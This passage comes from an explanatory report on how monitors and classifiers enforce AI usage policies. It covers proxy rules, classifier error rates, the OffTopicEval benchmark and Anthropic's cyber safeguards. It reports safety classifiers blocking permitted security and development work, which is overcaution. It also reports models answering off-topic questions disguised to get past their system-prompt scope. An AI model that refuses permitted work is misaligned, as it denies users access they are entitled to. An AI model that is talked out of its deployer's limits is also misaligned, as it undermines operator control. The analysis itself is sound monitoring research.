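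OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than one that reasons from the policy. Reasoning about every message is also slow and expensive, so the company uses smaller classifiers to select which content its reasoning model assesses.

Scores also depend heavily on how common violations are in the test. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models the policy of Bluesky, a social network. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, four leading models all reached an F1 of 0.92. The researchers also tested models on 1,000 random posts, 27 of which they judged to be violations. The best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 on these. It caught about 18 of the 27 violations and wrongly flagged about 15 other posts. Its false alarm rate was only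 1.5%, but nearly half of its flags were wrong. With just 27 violations, a few different verdicts would change the score noticeably.

The wording of the policy also mattered. Models given only short descriptions of each label flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Explaining the reasons behind the policy helped some models, but less consistently. So the proxy should probably list the permitted uses from the fourth step as explicit exceptions, wherever the text can show that an exception applies. Some disagreement will remain. When one model called a post rude and another called it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions to it.

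A company with few reviewers also needs to control how many safe conversations it flags. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their own classifier, Iris, with models that read a policy as input. Iris learned a single policy with 14 harm categories in training. They set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. One of the policy-reading models was Shieldstral, whose users write the policy as a yes-or-no question. Its score comes from the probabilities of the two answers, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026).

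| Model | F1 on requests, normal setting | Harmful requests caught at the 5% limit | Harmful responses caught at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (learned one policy) | 89% | 79% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89% | 47% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86% | 66% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 77% | 66% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 75% | 62% | 31% |
| Shieldstral | 74% | 40% | 66% |

DeepSeek's model nearly ties with Iris on F1, but in its normal setting it flags 8.6% of safe requests. It assigns near-certain probabilities to most of its verdicts, right or wrong, so a threshold strict enough to meet the 5% limit removes many correct flags along with the false ones.

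Reflection built Iris, wrote the policy and assembled the test, so the comparison favours Iris. On public test sets filtered to fit that policy, Iris came slightly behind the best general-purpose model. Iris also can't apply a new rule from its text alone, as the other models can. A developer might reasonably draft and test its proxies with a policy-reading model, then train a dedicated classifier once the wording has settled.

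A monitor for AI agents may first have to work out which policy applies, because an action that is fine in a personal workspace may need approval in a shared one. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose a policy from a library and then judge the agent's tool calls under that policy. Its average F1 on six benchmarks was 88%, compared with 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But one of the six contained only unsafe cases, so it could not be used to measure false alarms. On another, OpenAgentSafety, the model scored only 63%.

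### Accuracy on the proxy and accuracy on the rule

Like the tests of classifiers that sort conversations into work and personal use, these tests measure agreement with labels that are usually based on a text's content rather than the user's purpose. The Bluesky researchers judged each post from its words and pictures. In the Iris test, three language models voted on the label for each response. The requests were test prompts graded from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with no real user whose purpose anyone could check.

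The classifier's errors combine with the proxy's own. Suppose a classifier flags a share D of the requests that fall under the proxy and a share F of those that don't. Let c be the share of people with the forbidden purpose whose requests fall under the proxy, and q the share of permitted users whose requests do. If the classifier reads both groups' requests equally well, then for the original rule

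detection rate = c × D + (1 − c) × F,

false alarm rate = q × D + (1 − q) × F.

Suppose a classifier has D = 80% and F = 5%. Among users who ask about pseudonymous posts, 60% of the stalkers and 30% of the permitted users want a name outright. The monitor then detects 50% of the stalkers and falsely flags 27.5% of the permitted users, so the difference between the two rates falls from 75 percentage points to 22.5. Even a perfect classifier would detect only 60% of the stalkers and falsely flag 30% of the permitted users, because those are the shares of each group that match the proxy. Developers can measure D and F with a labelled test set, but they would need evidence from outside the conversations to estimate c and q.

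### An only-for rule for a narrow product

A deployer with a narrow product can often avoid judging purpose by listing what the product is for. Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot for booking appointments. It could copy the line "not for medical diagnosis" into its system prompt, or it could write:

"Only book, move or cancel appointments, give opening hours and directions, and repeat the clinic's printed instructions on preparing for a test. For anything else, give the clinic's phone number. If someone describes an emergency, tell them to call an ambulance."

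Under the first rule, the monitor can't tell whether the question about the 54-year-old woman's numb arm is a breach. Under the second, a reply that lists possible causes is a breach whether a patient, a student or a novelist asked. It is easier to prove from a log that someone broke an only-for rule than a not-for rule, and easier still when the permitted purposes are tasks a monitor can recognize.

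The student and the novelist lose little, since they can ask another chatbot, but patients may lose more. A woman who asks whether to take her blood pressure tablet on the morning of a test will get only a phone number if the printed instructions don't cover it. The clinic must also keep the list up to date and plan for questions outside it. Without the last sentence of the rule, the chatbot might give someone having a stroke the number of a closed reception desk.

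The new rule doesn't stop all diagnostic use, either. A patient who asks how to prepare for a colonoscopy may be trying to work out what her doctor suspects. The approach also doesn't suit a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody could list everything people may legitimately ask it.

The clinic also needs a model that keeps to the list. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, built 21 assistants with rules of this kind, including one that schedules medical appointments. Each system prompt set out a role, the allowed and forbidden behaviour, and a standard reply for anything out of scope. The researchers asked each assistant 50 permitted questions and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. They then had another model disguise the exam questions to look like part of the assistant's job. These are some of the results in English:

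| Model | Permitted questions answered | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

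These models are all more than a year old, and current ones probably do better. How much they differ still matters to a deployer choosing a cheap or open-weight model, because ordinary off-topic questions would not have revealed Qwen's weakness. Mistral refused most disguised questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the permitted ones.

One mistake could also lead to more. When Llama-3.3 was acting as a human resources assistant, its refusal rate on disguised questions fell from 69% to 3% after it had accepted one. A separate monitor that checks each reply on its own shouldn't have this weakness, because it wouldn't read the earlier mistake.

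Reminding the model of its instructions after each user message greatly helped some models. It raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate on disguised questions from 4% to 85% and barely reduced its answers to permitted ones. But it also cut the share of permitted questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered from 97% to 57%. A deployer therefore has to test whether its own product answers disguised questions and whether it refuses permitted ones.

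The benchmark probably understates how hard the task is for the clinic. A question about a numb arm resembles a request to book an appointment much more than an algebra problem does. The researchers also kept only permitted questions that all three annotators considered in scope, so the test leaves out the borderline requests that real patients would send.

### Blocked without breaking a rule

Anthropic warns users that a block on a cybersecurity request "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy. The policy allows authorized testing, but the safeguards judge requests by type of activity and block those that "may indicate" prohibited or high-risk use, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Blocked activities include penetration testing and exploit development. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic considers many of these activities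 routine professional work and is restricting them until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users. A tester with her client's signed permission can therefore follow the policy and still be blocked.

Even the strictest category, which the support article describes as activity that is "almost always used maliciously", catches legitimate work. In another document, Anthropic says defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading defences and copying data out of a network. Anthropic prohibits them anyway because they could do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

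A proxy like this is worth enforcing partly because a developer can test it on labelled examples and publish how often it fails, which it can't do for a rule about intentions. People who send the same request also get the same treatment, and nobody has to prove their good character. Before signing a contract, a security firm can read a published proxy to find out which parts of the job Claude will not do.

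That last advantage depends on how much the developer publishes. A list of blocked activities gives the firm a rough idea, but the classifier's threshold determines what happens to a particular request. Publishing more would help honest customers plan but also show attackers what to avoid.

Customers can object that they agreed to the policy, not to the proxy. If the proxy blocks authorized tests, people without special access can't use the policy's exemption for them. SC Media, citing The Register, describes complaints that Claude's safeguards flagged ordinary software development, structural biology and security teaching materials. Claude Code users filed more than 30 such reports in April 2026. That is very few for such a widely used product, but most people who are wrongly blocked probably rephrase the request or give up without reporting it.

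Verification can restore some of the lost access, but it burdens the user. Anthropic has offered three levels of access to verified security professionals since October 2026, but not on its free plan. Independent researchers can apply only for the level called "Defense", according to Anthropic's instructions for applicants. Some of the complaints SC Media describes came from people who already had approval, but the system failed to recognize it when they used Claude through its programming interface.

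The consequences of a flag should depend on how well the proxy matches the rule. Anthropic can respond to a flag by adding instructions to Claude's system prompt, which may change only one answer in the conversation, so a mistake does the user little harm. Suspending an account by mistake does much more harm, but the policy allows Anthropic to suspend an account even if it only suspects a violation.

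Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 without knowing whether they were trying to develop a pathogen, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. They had got around its geographic restrictions and concealed what their work was for. Concealment is only weak evidence of a weapons programme, since a company might also hide its research from competitors. But access from an unsupported region was reason enough to close the accounts, as it was for those used for distillation. When a developer has only a proxy as evidence, it seems fairer to limit the answer and have a person investigate before closing any account.

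### Usage terms that software can read

Several formats let a publisher write usage terms as structured data instead of prose. ODRL, the Open Digital Rights Language, has been a web standard since 2018. It expresses each term as a permission, a prohibition or a duty, any of which can have constraints. A constraint names something to measure, a comparison and a value. "Not for medical diagnosis" becomes a prohibition on using the model where the purpose equals medical diagnosis. "Not after 31 December" has the same structure, with a date in place of the purpose.

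Software can evaluate the second constraint by reading a clock, but to evaluate the first, someone has to supply the user's purpose. ODRL has no standard field for who should supply it or how they would know it. A constraint can include a status, such as the number of uses so far, but not the source of that number.

The Data Privacy Vocabulary, maintained by a community group at the web standards body W3C, provides shared names for purposes, kinds of data and safeguards. It arranges purposes in a hierarchy, so software can infer that a ban on marketing covers direct marketing. It also has terms for the result of a compliance check or an audit, but these don't record whether a monitor could have reached the same result while the model was running.

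A use case card describes one application of an AI system, including its intended purpose, the people involved and its risk level under the EU AI Act. Cards would help with the first of the five steps, because the developer has to spell out who does what. But they are written for people who assess a system, and a monitor couldn't enforce one.

Ordinary model cards give a monitor even less to check. Chae and colleagues describe Hugging Face cards as a block of structured metadata followed by free text. Software can read the licence name from the metadata, but out-of-scope statements are usually in the prose. Many safety sections contain only a statement like "may generate harmful content", which a monitor cannot test.

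Some newer systems enforce machine-readable rules on AI agents at runtime. Chakrabarti and colleagues mention one that restricts an agent's tools based on the user's request, and another that converts a written policy into a tree of conditions and checks the agent against it. These systems can check rules about an agent's actions because they have access to those actions. A condition about why the user wants the result would be as hard to evaluate in these systems as in ODRL.

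None of ODRL, the Data Privacy Vocabulary and use case cards has a standard field that records whether a term can be checked at runtime. Developers could add the results of the five steps to each term. For the rule on rejecting job candidates, the entry might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deciding fact | A qualified person reviewed the recommendation and could change it |
| Evidence | An approval with the reviewer's name and the time |
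| Who holds the evidence | The employer |
| Proxy | No rejection email without an approval in the log |
| Known errors | Blocks rejections approved in another system; misses approvals given without reading |
| Other checks | Audit of a sample of files |

A single field marked "checkable: yes" would not be enough, because the answer depends on whose monitor does the checking.
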